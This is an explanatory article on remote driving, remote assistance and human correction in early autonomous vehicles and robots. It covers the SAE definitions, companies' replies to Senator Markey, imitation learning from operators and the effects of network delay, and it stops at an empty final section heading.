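# Teleoperation and human oversight in the early development of autonomous vehicles and robots

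## What do remote driving, remote assistance and monitoring mean?

Teleoperation is the direct control of a machine's movements by a person at a distance. It began in places where people could not safely work, such as laboratories that handled radioactive material, and spread to the seabed and to space. Developers of robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery robots and humanoid robots now use it too, along with less direct forms of remote help, because their machines can do most of a job alone but not yet all of it. Some of the people who oversee these machines sit inside the vehicle. Others work at a desk in another city or country, and their work ranges from steering to watching a screen. "Remote operator" means anyone who drives, assists or monitors from a distance.

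Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, until a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. A remote driver would have looked through the car's cameras and backed it out with a wheel and pedals or on-screen controls. A remote assistant would have told the car that the street was closed, or drawn a route out, and the car's own software would have driven that route if it judged it safe. A remote monitor would have seen the obstruction and could have called the police or sent a colleague, but could not have moved the car.

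### The terms of the SAE standard

Most of the vocabulary for these jobs comes from J3016, a voluntary standard that SAE International publishes as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its central term is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people. Someone who decides that a robotaxi should overtake the bus in front is therefore doing part of the driving task. The task excludes deciding where and when to travel, so a dispatcher who sends the robotaxi to a new address is not driving it.

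An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can perform all of that task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE's examples include a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The ADS may reach this condition by pulling onto the shoulder or returning to a depot, but stopping in the current lane can also qualify. Because the definition concerns crash risk, a stopped robotaxi can meet it even while blocking an ambulance.

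SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver constantly watches the road and corrects it. At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, but a person must be ready to take over when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the ADS also handles its own failures and reaches a minimal risk condition without needing a person to take over. The levels describe what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a company's claim that its car is Level 4 isn't evidence of how well the car drives. According to SAE, no set of tests can establish a level, and a car designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits at the wheel to catch its mistakes.

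J3016 defines remote driving as a remote driver performing part or all of the driving task in real time, with the ability to overrule the ADS on steering and speed. The definition also includes performing the fallback remotely, which means responding to a system failure or to leaving the design domain. In remote assistance, a remote assistant gives "information or advice" to a driverless vehicle when its ADS meets a situation it cannot manage, but the ADS keeps performing the complete driving task. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. In another example, a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and the assistant gives it a new pathway around them.

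Whether a remote person drives or assists a vehicle affects its level of automation. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) gives the example of a passing manoeuvre. The vehicle is Level 3 if the remote person drives it through the manoeuvre, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions that the vehicle carries out on its own. A company that wants to describe its fleet as Level 4 therefore has a reason to limit its remote staff to assistance. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently, and "autonomous" because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help.

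### A scale of human authority

A remote person's authority over a car can range from watching it to steering it, with several levels in between. The table orders these levels by how much of the vehicle's movement the person determines.

| What the remote person does | Who performs the driving task | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watches video and vehicle status | The ADS | The ADS can drive on, though its makers may have it pull over |
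| Answers a question, such as what an object is | The ADS | No answer arrives; the ADS decides alone, waits or parks |
| Approves a plan that the vehicle has proposed | The ADS, after its own check | The plan stays unapproved; the vehicle stays put or parks |
| Proposes a path | The ADS, which can refuse the path | The ADS completes or abandons the manoeuvre using its own sensors |
| Issues a short movement command | Disputed: it depends on whether the ADS checks and executes the command | The vehicle has to end the movement and hold itself still |
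| Steers and brakes | The remote person | The vehicle has lost its driver and needs a separate means of stopping |

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked autonomous vehicle developers about their remote staff, and his office published seven replies in one file. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the truck company Aurora; the others came from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Zoox's staff monitor its robotaxis but give guidance only when a vehicle requests it. Waymo's staff handle questions as small as whether a cabin is clean. When a Motional car meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get around a blockage. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest choices that may take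 the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour.

Other tools give remote staff more control. Waymo has one that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's staff can "nudge" a car a short way forward or back. Of the seven companies, only Tesla described the highest level of control, in which staff drive the car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

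A failed link matters most in remote driving, because it cuts the driver off from the vehicle. If the ADS is driving when the connection drops, it still controls the vehicle. Interiano wrote that if a specialist does not respond, for whatever reason, an Aurora truck carries out a safe manoeuvre itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional and Nuro also have their vehicles come to a safe state when the connection is lost. These are the companies' own accounts of their designs, and none of the seven replies gives results from a test in which the link dropped.

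A safe stop can also leave a car stuck. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) discussed Waymo vehicles that stood still during a local power outage and suggested two possible causes, which it acknowledged were speculation. The wireless networks may have failed along with the power, so that no advice could reach the cars, or the advice may have reached them and the ADS rejected all of it. An assistant who can only advise cannot fix the second problem, because the ADS makes the final decision.

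### The equivalents in robotics

Robotics has older names for similar arrangements. In direct teleoperation, the counterpart of remote driving, the robot follows the movements of a person or a joystick. In shared control, a person and software control the same movement at the same time. For example, the operator might guide a robot's hand towards a cup while software sets the force of the grip. Road vehicles can also use shared control. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes an onboard controller that blocks a remote operator's steering inputs when they could lead to a collision. The paper also warns that "teleoperator" refers to the machine in robotics but to the person in road-vehicle research.

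In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches progress and steps in when necessary, while a computer at the machine's end connects its sensors to its motors. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea with William Ferrell in the 1960s. They were trying to work out how people could manipulate objects at a great distance, such as on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so an operator on Earth sees the effect of a command more than two and a half seconds after giving it. People working under such a delay tend to make a small move and wait to see its effect before making the next. In 1967 Ferrell and Sheridan proposed sending the distant machine a subgoal instead of a stream of movements, and letting it reach the subgoal using its own sensors.

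Remote assistance of vehicles has much in common with this, including its tolerance of a slow connection, but Sheridan's supervisor watches the machine. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stressed that the company's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only to specific requests. An assistant working this way learns only of difficulties that the machine recognises, and so lacks the supervisor's chance to catch an error it has not noticed.

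### Where the boundary is disputed

Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by the stage at which the vehicle's software processes the remote person's input. They divide driving software into three stages, borrowing from a model of human information processing that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. In the "sense" stage the software locates the vehicle, identifies the objects around it and predicts where they will go. In the "plan" stage it chooses a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a collision-free path, then the speed along that path. In the "act" stage controllers turn the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The remote person is assisting if the vehicle processes their input only at the sense or plan stage, and driving if it processes the input at the act stage.

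This test does not depend on what equipment the operator uses. Suppose a car cannot tell whether a dark patch ahead is a shadow or an obstacle. An operator could turn a steering wheel to show whether they would go around it, and the car could use that gesture as information about the patch without turning its own wheels. This would be remote assistance, even though the operator used a steering wheel. Shi and colleagues show that German law on Level 4 vehicles fits the same scheme. Its "technical supervisor" may release or suggest a manoeuvre, but the vehicle must check it and may reject it.

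This rule is clear to engineers but harder for outsiders to apply, because it depends on software they cannot see. For example, Waymo's 2 mph tool moves the car at fixed steering angles. The specialist is assisting if the planner receives the prompt as a short path to check, but driving if the controllers receive a speed and a wheel angle. In its letter, Waymo mentions the tool in the same answer in which it denies using remote drivers, and does not describe where the prompt enters the software.

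J3016 lists manoeuvre planning as part of the driving task, and it defines remote driving as performing part or all of that task. An assistant who picks the way around a construction zone certainly seems to be planning a manoeuvre, which would make them a remote driver. SAE International avoids this conclusion by stipulating that the ADS performs the complete task even while a human assists it. That is reasonable as long as the ADS checks the proposal against what it senses and can reject it. It is much less convincing when the advice amounts to telling the ADS to disregard what it senses, as with the empty bag. The car has detected an obstacle, and a person tells it that the obstacle does not matter. If the person is wrong, the car may hit whatever is there, and a human decision will have determined that outcome even though nobody touched the steering.

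Shi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that when an assistant sends a vehicle into an area it would not have entered based on its own information, the vehicle may be operating outside its design domain, where it cannot avoid collisions reliably. They therefore require the assistant to monitor the vehicle continuously in that situation, though they still call this assistance.

Critics and defenders of the industry's wording tend to address different questions. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) likened a request for help to phoning a friend. The safety engineer Koopman (2026) replied in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car phoning a friend is not really in autonomous mode. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the industry's wording on the grounds that the ADS has gained information from a source it treats as trustworthy and remains responsible for what it does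 next. That is a fair account of who executes the manoeuvre, which determines how much harm a delay or a lost link can cause. It does not answer Koopman if the question is what the software can do alone, since a trip that went well because a person correctly identified a bag is evidence about the software and the person together.

Sources also disagree about how to classify monitoring. Shi and colleagues report that several surveys treat it as a third type of remote operation, alongside driving and assistance. Shi and colleagues themselves argue that a person can watch effectively only with a defined purpose, so monitoring belongs to whichever task it serves. The British standards body's vocabulary (BSI, 2023), adapted from advice by the Law Commission, counts monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving if the person is beyond line of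 sight. Someone watching from there, ready to press a stop button, therefore counts as driving even before pressing it. The 2022 edition followed SAE's wording, which does not single out people who monitor in this way.

The definitions also differ on how to classify pressing a button to stop a vehicle remotely. SAE lists real-time braking under remote driving. Shi and colleagues classify deactivating a defective vehicle as operator-initiated assistance. They also discuss a 2025 framework by Wolf and others that puts a remotely triggered safe stop in a separate category, "remote intervention", along with releasing a vehicle to start its ride and sounding its horn. A company can therefore say that its staff never drive its vehicles and be correct under one of these definitions, even though the same staff would count as remote drivers under another.

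## Why put a human in control before the machine can work alone?

Developers put people in control of unfinished machines for five main reasons. Operators produce the recordings that software learns from, and they show whether the hardware can do the job before the software exists. They also handle situations too rare for the software to have learned, free stuck machines remotely, and keep a service running while the company finds out what its customers need. Better software reduces some of these needs much more than others, so a company with good software may still employ many remote staff.

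### What an operator contributes

When a robot fails to thread a zip tie, the cause may be its fingers, its cameras or its software. Having a person control the robot helps to identify which. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a pair of robot arms that an operator controls by moving a second, smaller pair by hand. The arms are accurate only to 5–8 millimetres, yet operators used them to thread zip ties, push a memory module into a computer motherboard and juggle a ping-pong ball. This showed that low-cost arms could do delicate work. If the operators had failed, better software would probably not have helped.

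On the road, operators mostly handle situations the software has rarely or never encountered. Interiano gives the example of an unusual road closure, where an Aurora truck benefits from human judgment. Such closures differ, and any one truck encounters few of them, so Aurora would wait a long time and collect little experience if it kept its trucks off the road until they could handle every closure alone.

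Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that low-speed remote driving lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. If Motional's remote agents cannot resolve a problem, however, the car stays where it stopped and the company may send someone out.

Remote staff also help a company learn what customers want. Tesla's riders can talk to an operator, who can change the destination, and Waymo's assistants check whether a cabin is occupied. Taxi drivers did these things besides driving, and a company may not think of all of them until passengers ask. 1X's household robot NEO relies on remote staff for chores it has not learned, so the company can see which chores owners request before writing software for them. This motive is an inference from the work the staff do, and there is less evidence for it than for the other four.

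The need to test hardware fades first, although it returns with each new hand or sensor. The need for training data changes more than it fades, as operators move from demonstrating whole tasks to correcting occasional mistakes. Requests for help should become rarer. Waymo claims in its letter that better software has materially reduced requests per mile, and Motional reports that the mix of requests has changed too. But staff may still have more work, because a fleet that drives ten times as far and requests help half as often per mile makes five times as many requests. Tesla expects to keep expanding remote assistance as its service grows. Some recovery work and rider support will remain however well a car drives, since tyres will burst and passengers will leave bags behind.

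### How a robot learns from an operator

In robotics, the most valuable thing an operator produces is often data. In imitation learning, an operator makes the robot do a task while a computer records what the robot senses and what the operator does. Developers then train a neural network on the recordings until it can predict the operator's movements. This network is the robot's policy, a program that takes in what the robot senses at each moment and outputs the next movement. The developers run it on the robot and correct what goes wrong.

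The operator can move the robot in several ways. With a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers, software calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's hand where the operator's hand is. With leader arms, as in ALOHA, each joint of a small arm sets the matching joint of a larger "follower" arm, so no such calculation is needed. Zhao and colleagues preferred leader arms for precise work because the usual software for calculating joint angles often failed in the awkward arm positions that such work requires, and because the leader arm's weight slowed the operator's hand and damped its tremor. A motion-capture suit records the whole body, which works well for a robot built like a person. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Tesla trained its humanoid robots with workers in such suits and headsets, and that it has also used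 remote operators to run the robots at a public event.

Fifty times a second, ALOHA records observations consisting of images from four webcams, two of them on the robot's wrists, and the joint positions of the follower arms. It records the joint positions of the leader arms as the action because they carry information about force. When the follower's fingers close on a battery, they stop, but the operator can keep squeezing the leader's fingers. The gap between the two positions determines how hard the motors press, and a recording of the follower alone would not capture it.

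Zhao and colleagues recorded 50 demonstrations for each of five tasks and 100 for a sixth. Each demonstration lasted 8–14 seconds, so each task had only 10–20 minutes of data. They trained a separate network from scratch for each task, which took about five hours on a single graphics card, and tested it 25 times. The robot inserted a battery into a remote control in 96% of attempts, put a shoe on a model foot in 92%, opened a zip-lock bag in 88% and opened a small sauce cup in 84%. It hung a strip of tape on a box in only 64% and threaded a velcro cable tie in only 20%. The paper's abstract gives success rates of 80–90%, which leaves out these two weakest tasks. With 25 attempts per task, the difference between 88% and 96% is two attempts, so the exact ranking means little. Still, this was a large improvement in 2023, because the earlier imitation methods they tried for comparison never completed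 any of the six tasks.

The operators' variability made learning harder. In a simulated task where one arm hands a cube to the other, the policy succeeded 86% of the time when trained on scripted demonstrations, but only 50% when trained on human ones. A person hands over the cube in a slightly different place each time, and the network has to learn which differences matter.

### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

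A more basic problem, seen with the cable tie, is that each mistake left the robot in a worse position for the next stage. The robot lifted the tie in 92% of attempts, grasped its free end in mid-air in 40%, and pushed that end through the loop in 20%. The loop is 3 millimetres wide, and an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp can grow to more than 10 millimetres by the time the arms attempt the insertion. Poor contrast between the black tie and its background also made the task harder.

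When a policy trained on an operator's demonstrations drifts slightly off course, it must act on observations unlike any in its training data. An operator who performs the task well rarely drifts this way, and so rarely shows how to recover. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further off course. Researchers call this compounding error.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on how bad this can get in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result. Suppose that a task takes T steps and that each step can cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that the policy departs from the expert's choice with average probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Then:

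expected extra cost of the policy, compared with the expert ≤ T²ε

For an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, this gives 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10. A policy that copies the expert correctly 99.9% of the time in tests on the expert's own recordings could therefore go wrong on an average of 10 steps out of 100 when it runs by itself.

The square appears because a longer task has more steps where a first mistake can happen and more steps left to spoil afterwards. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of error at step one and none later. If that error ruins the whole run, the expected number of spoiled steps is 10. If the errors are spread evenly and any one of them ruins the rest of the run, the expected number is about 5. If the policy always recovers at once, it is 0.1.

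The bound describes the worst case and is uninformative for long tasks. The extra cost can never exceed T, the number of steps, but with an error rate of 0.001 the bound is larger than T for any task over 1,000 steps. A robot that receives 50 commands a second reaches that length in 20 seconds.

One response is to have the policy make fewer decisions. ALOHA's policy predicts a sequence of movements at once, which Zhao and colleagues call action chunking. In their simulated tests, the average success rate rose from 1% when the policy predicted one step at a time to 44% when it predicted 100. It declined slightly for longer sequences, partly because the robot reacted too little to what was happening. Chunking gives the robot fewer chances to drift, but doesn't teach it to recover when it does.

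### Learning from corrections

The other response is to collect data in the situations the robot gets into. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. An expert demonstrates the task, and the developers train a policy on the demonstrations. The policy then attempts the task, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to the original data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat. After several rounds, the data covers the policy's typical mistakes and the expert's responses to them.

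Under DAgger's assumptions, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the task:

expected extra cost ≤ uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with T

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always correct the error within one step, u is about 1, and the example gives 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 (ignoring the constant), a hundredth of the earlier figure.

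The comparison makes DAgger look somewhat better than it is, because ε means something different in the two formulas. In the first, it is the error rate in the expert's situations. In the second, it is the error rate in the situations that the policies themselves reach, including messy ones, where a rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve. The result also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one mistake, such as spilling a cup of coffee, can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), which reviews later proofs, gives the same contrast between quadratic and linear growth, and its linear result also requires that the expert can recover.

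The original form of DAgger is awkward for a robot arm because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, providing the correct actions through a teleoperation interface while the robot follows its own policy is slow and unnatural. Developers therefore use a variant in which the operator watches the robot, takes over when it is about to fail, and then hands back control. The recording of the takeover serves as the correction.

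The company Physical Intelligence combined this variant with learning from trial and error. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. It first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. Operators then demonstrated a particular task, such as making espresso, and the company improved the model on that task in three steps:

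1. The robot attempts the task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. If an action brings success closer than this network expected, the action counts as good.
3. The model trains on all the attempts, with a label showing whether each action was good. When the robot later works alone, the developers ask the model for good actions.

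The method always labels the operator's corrections as good, whatever the second network estimates. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this is reasonable only if operators always correct the robot well. Unlike pure imitation, the method can also learn from failures, because the label distinguishes actions to copy from actions to avoid.

The table gives the amount of practice and the results for four tasks. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour, and the gains are relative to the same model before it practised on the robot.

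| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Success above 90%; throughput up by 50% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; throughput doubled |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Success below the 90% range; failures roughly halved; throughput more than doubled |
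| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | Success above 90%; failures roughly halved; throughput more than doubled |

These are the company's own results from November 2025. It also reported that a robot made espresso for 13 hours, and that another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption.

The results are good evidence that practice on the robot adds something the demonstrations had not supplied, but they show less clearly how much of the gain came from the operators. The robot folding T-shirts improved without any corrections, from its own attempts and people's judgments of success. The other three tasks combined such attempts with corrections, and none of the comparisons trains the same task with and without corrections. In a further test, the model learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. According to the main text, this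 used no corrections, but the appendix lists several hundred attempts with them, so this test doesn't settle the question either.

Amin and colleagues give corrections a limited role. Taking over disrupts the robot's movement, operators intervene inconsistently, and they cannot easily improve subtle qualities such as speed. Corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not have found by itself. Once the robot folded T-shirts almost as fast as the people who had trained it, those people found it hard to correct.

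Other developers have since adapted the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to humanoid robots for shops, using a different model with separate parts for interpreting the scene and controlling the movements. It addresses the same problem, which is that a policy trained only on teleoperated demonstrations cannot be better than those demonstrations or improve from its own work. It also treats every human correction as a good example.

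### Assistance sessions as training data for vehicles

A remote assistance session can produce a similar record. When a Motional agent approves or replaces a car's proposed plan, the car's sensor data describes the situation, and the agent's choice shows what a person would have done there. In its letter, Motional calls these reviewed plans potential "high-confidence training data", which it intends to use to reduce its fleet's need for assistance.

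Unlike in a robot demonstration, the agent never steers, so this data can teach the software where to go but not how hard to turn the wheel.

An operator watching a robot arm can take over as soon as they see a mistake, even if the robot's software has detected nothing wrong. But a car that requests help only when its software reports low confidence produces no assistance data when the software is wrong and its reported confidence is high. Because assistance data covers these unnoticed errors badly, it is a poor substitute for DAgger, in which the expert reviews every situation the policy reached. Developers need to find the unnoticed errors in other ways, such as by having safety drivers on board or searching the logs afterwards.

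Companies also differ in which session records they keep and how they use them. Interiano wrote that Aurora records every session from the moment a specialist opens the assistance software and reviews the recordings to improve its product and internal policies. May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log but does not keep the raw data streamed to them once a session ends. May Mobility also turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training its agents, and Waymo's new assistants practise on playbacks of real events. Some of what companies learn from their sessions therefore makes their staff better at helping without reducing how much help the vehicles need.

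None of this shows how much assistance data has improved any vehicle. Motional says one kind of request became less common because its vehicles got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles, but it doesn't say how much of that improvement came from its agents' decisions.

### The case against relying on operators

Collecting data by teleoperation takes a lot of human time. ALOHA's operators worked for 30–60 minutes to record 10–20 minutes of data per task, because they had to put the objects back after each attempt and sometimes made mistakes. About three minutes of work for each minute of data is manageable for a single task, but not easily at the scale of recent models. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to record 20,000 hours of demonstrations with no time lost to resets or mistakes, or thirty years at ALOHA's ratio.

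More robots and better equipment help researchers collect more data. *ALOHA 2* (2024) attributes the limited scale and dexterity of robot data to hardware that is expensive, fragile and difficult to operate. It presents a sturdier version of ALOHA and a fleet that can collect thousands of demonstrations a day. Even so, 3,000 demonstrations of ten seconds each, about the length of those in the original ALOHA experiments, add up to little more than eight hours of data.

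Corrections use people's time more efficiently at first because they focus on what the robot gets wrong. Each useful correction takes longer to collect as the robot improves. An operator watches about ten attempts to record one if the robot fails once in ten, and about a thousand if it fails once in a thousand. Vehicles that request help avoid most of this waiting, but they don't request it for errors they fail to detect. Robots that learn from their own attempts need fewer corrections, but Amin and colleagues still relied on people to judge the attempts and reset the scene between them.

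Relying on operators also carries a commercial risk. If they can complete any job that the machine cannot, a company can sell the service before its software is ready. Customers get what they paid for, and the company gains experience that it could not get in a laboratory. But its revenue then depends on the operators, and every new city or household brings unfamiliar situations that require more of them. Managers under pressure to grow may find it easier to hire another operator than to solve a rare problem in software.

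A company can defend this arrangement if the operators' work steadily reduces the need for operators. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen, which would be consistent with this. But Waymo and May Mobility treat the frequency of requests as confidential, and Aurora gave Senator Markey no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether, or how quickly, these companies are becoming less dependent on their operators.

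## How does remote driving work, and what does delay do to it?

A remote driver sits at a desk with screens and usually a steering wheel and pedals. A mobile network carries video from the car's cameras to the desk and the driver's commands back to the car. Both transmissions take time, during which the car keeps moving and the traffic around it changes.

### One control cycle

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a remotely driven car. Seven things have to happen before the car slows down:

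1. A camera on the car captures the pedestrian. At 20 frames a second, up to 50 milliseconds (ms) can pass before the next frame.
2. A computer on the car compresses the video.
3. The car's modem sends the video over the mobile network.
4. A computer at the desk decompresses the video and displays it.
5. The driver notices the pedestrian and presses the brake pedal.
6. The computer at the desk sends the command back over the network.
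7. The car's computer passes the command to the brakes, which begin to act.

Engineers call the delay over the first four steps glass-to-glass latency, because it runs from the glass of the camera lens to the glass of the screen. Steps 6 and 7 add the command latency. A driver on board also needs time to react, so only these two latencies are specific to remote driving.

Uncompressed full-HD video at 20 frames a second takes about 1,000 megabits a second. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that LTE, the 4G mobile standard, has an average available capacity of 3–8 megabits a second. The car therefore has to compress a single camera's stream by more than 99%, and heavier compression loses more detail.

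Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*, used an online survey to estimate how much loss of video quality drivers would accept. He analysed answers from 70 people, who watched clips of real driving at different quality levels and judged whether they could drive by them. For eight of the ten scenes, he estimated that 0.3–0.8 megabits a second would be enough. For the other two, a suburban street on a rainy night and a highway in rain at dawn or dusk, people rejected every quality level. They only watched the clips, so the survey measures their confidence, not how well they would have driven.

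The network often causes less of the delay than the equipment at either end. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, a system built at the Technical University of Munich had a glass-to-glass (camera to screen) latency of 150–200 ms over LTE, but switching from a cable to LTE added a median of only 36 ms. In a letter to Senator Markey, May Mobility reported a delay of 100–140 ms from vehicle to agent for its remote assistance service.

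The car itself can add more delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a test vehicle whose steering lagged the remote driver's commands by up to 750 ms in about 250 seconds of recorded driving. Steering response depends largely on the vehicle's own control system, so a faster network would not have removed most of this lag. The researchers considered the vehicle safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h (12 mph).

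Delay also varies from moment to moment, mostly because of the network. The signal weakens behind a building, too many users connect to the same mast, or the modem switches to another mast. Neumeier measured German mobile networks from moving cars and concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but not at all times, because network performance varied too much.

A driver can learn to allow for a constant delay by steering slightly early. If the delay jumps between 100 and 400 ms, they can't tell whether the car has failed to respond to a command or the picture is late. Earlier trials reviewed in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) found that drivers cope better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. The computer at the desk can even out the variation by holding back frames that arrive early, but this increases the average delay.

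Not every study has found that constant delay is easier to drive with than varying delay. Neumeier could not confirm it, but his participants drove with the two kinds of delay on different roads, which makes the comparison weak.

### How far the car travels during the delay

In 300 ms, a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph, 4.0 metres at 30 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph. The table adds the distance the car covers while the driver reacts and while the car brakes, assuming a one-second reaction time and hard braking on a dry road (deceleration of 7 m/s²).

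| Speed | During 300 ms of delay | During a 1-second reaction | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 7 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 12.8 m | 30 m |
| 65 mph | 8.7 m | 29.1 m | 60.3 m | 98 m |

With a driver on board, the stopping distance would be shorter by the first figure in each row. The delay therefore lengthens the stopping distance by about 23% at 10 mph and about 10% at 65 mph.

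Driving more slowly can make up for this. Neumeier developed an algorithm that suggests a lower speed when latency rises, taking into account braking distance, the vehicle ahead and curves in the road. On the table's assumptions, a remote driver with 300 ms of delay would have to slow to 27 mph to stop in the same distance as an on-board driver at 30 mph, and to about 61 mph to match one at 65 mph. If stopping distance were the only problem, remote driving would need only slightly lower speeds.

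Delay is harder to compensate for when steering, because steering requires constant small corrections. A driver who sees the car drifting left steers right, but the picture doesn't change at once, so they steer further. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, they have steered too far and have to steer back, which makes the car weave. The problem is worse at higher speeds. During a 300 ms delay, a car pointing 5 degrees away from its lane moves about 35 centimetres sideways at 30 mph, and about 76 centimetres at 65 mph.

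### Where the 300 ms limit comes from

Writers on remote driving often give 300 ms as the longest delay a driver can handle. One source for this is a simulator study that Neumeier and five colleagues published in 2019. Their 28 participants drove with no added delay, with 150 ms and with 300 ms. They drove a pylon course that required a lot of steering at higher speed, a winding road and a slow parking task. They also drove a longer route on which the delay changed from section to section.

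The effect of delay depended on the task. In Neumeier's account of the results, delay made no significant difference to parking. On the winding road, driving with 150 ms of delay was similar to driving with none, but with 300 ms people drove more slowly and held their position in the lane less steadily. On the pylon course, drivers left the lane significantly more often with 300 ms, and even 150 ms changed their speed and how far they turned the wheel. The median score for perceived workload rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 with 150 ms and 13 with 300 ms.

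Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms was sufficient for "skilled and trained" remote drivers. He also wrote that even 150 ms might be too much for safe driving on the pylon course, and he described the results as preliminary because the study used few delays, participants and scenarios. People who cite 300 ms as a general limit leave out these qualifications. The study supports only the claim that 300 ms does little harm in a slow parking task and noticeable harm where a driver has to steer quickly.

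A newer experiment also found a threshold at 300 ms. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people control a vehicle remotely with communication delays from 0 to 900 ms, and performance held up consistently up to that point.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays, with less clear results. Twenty-five people, mostly recruited around a university, each made five drives in a simulator. They dealt with situations that might make an automated car call for help, such as a construction site, a broken traffic signal, a box rolling into the road and pedestrians getting off a bus. In four of the drives, the researchers added 100 or 300 ms of delay and compressed the video to 2 or 0.5 megabits a second. The other drive had no added delay and good video.

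The simulator already took 413 ms to show the result of a steering input, so the drives with "300 ms" had a total delay of about 700 ms. Even the best drive had more delay than the usual limit allows, yet people completed it. A delay figure can mislead if the study doesn't state what it includes. Reporting only the added delay understates how much delay the participants tolerated.

People reversed the direction of the steering wheel more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms, which is consistent with the overshooting described above. The estimated crash rate was 2.29 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest fall in crashes to a rate more than seven times as high. Crashes were too rare among the 25 participants to show whether the longer delay increased them, so the lack of a significant increase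 is not evidence that the longer delay was safe.

The paper also reports that delay and poor video raised drivers' heart rates, and suggests using such signals to detect overload early. But its results table also shows an increase in the time between heartbeats, which should fall when heart rate rises. This discrepancy needs checking before anyone uses the heart-rate data to build a warning system.

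Together, the trials suggest that driving gets gradually harder as delay grows, at a rate that depends on speed and how much steering the task needs. They do not establish a delay below which remote driving is safe. Two of the three took place in simulators, where mistakes have no real consequences, and participants who expect hazards may be more alert than a remote driver at the end of a working day.

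### What a remote driver cannot see, hear or feel

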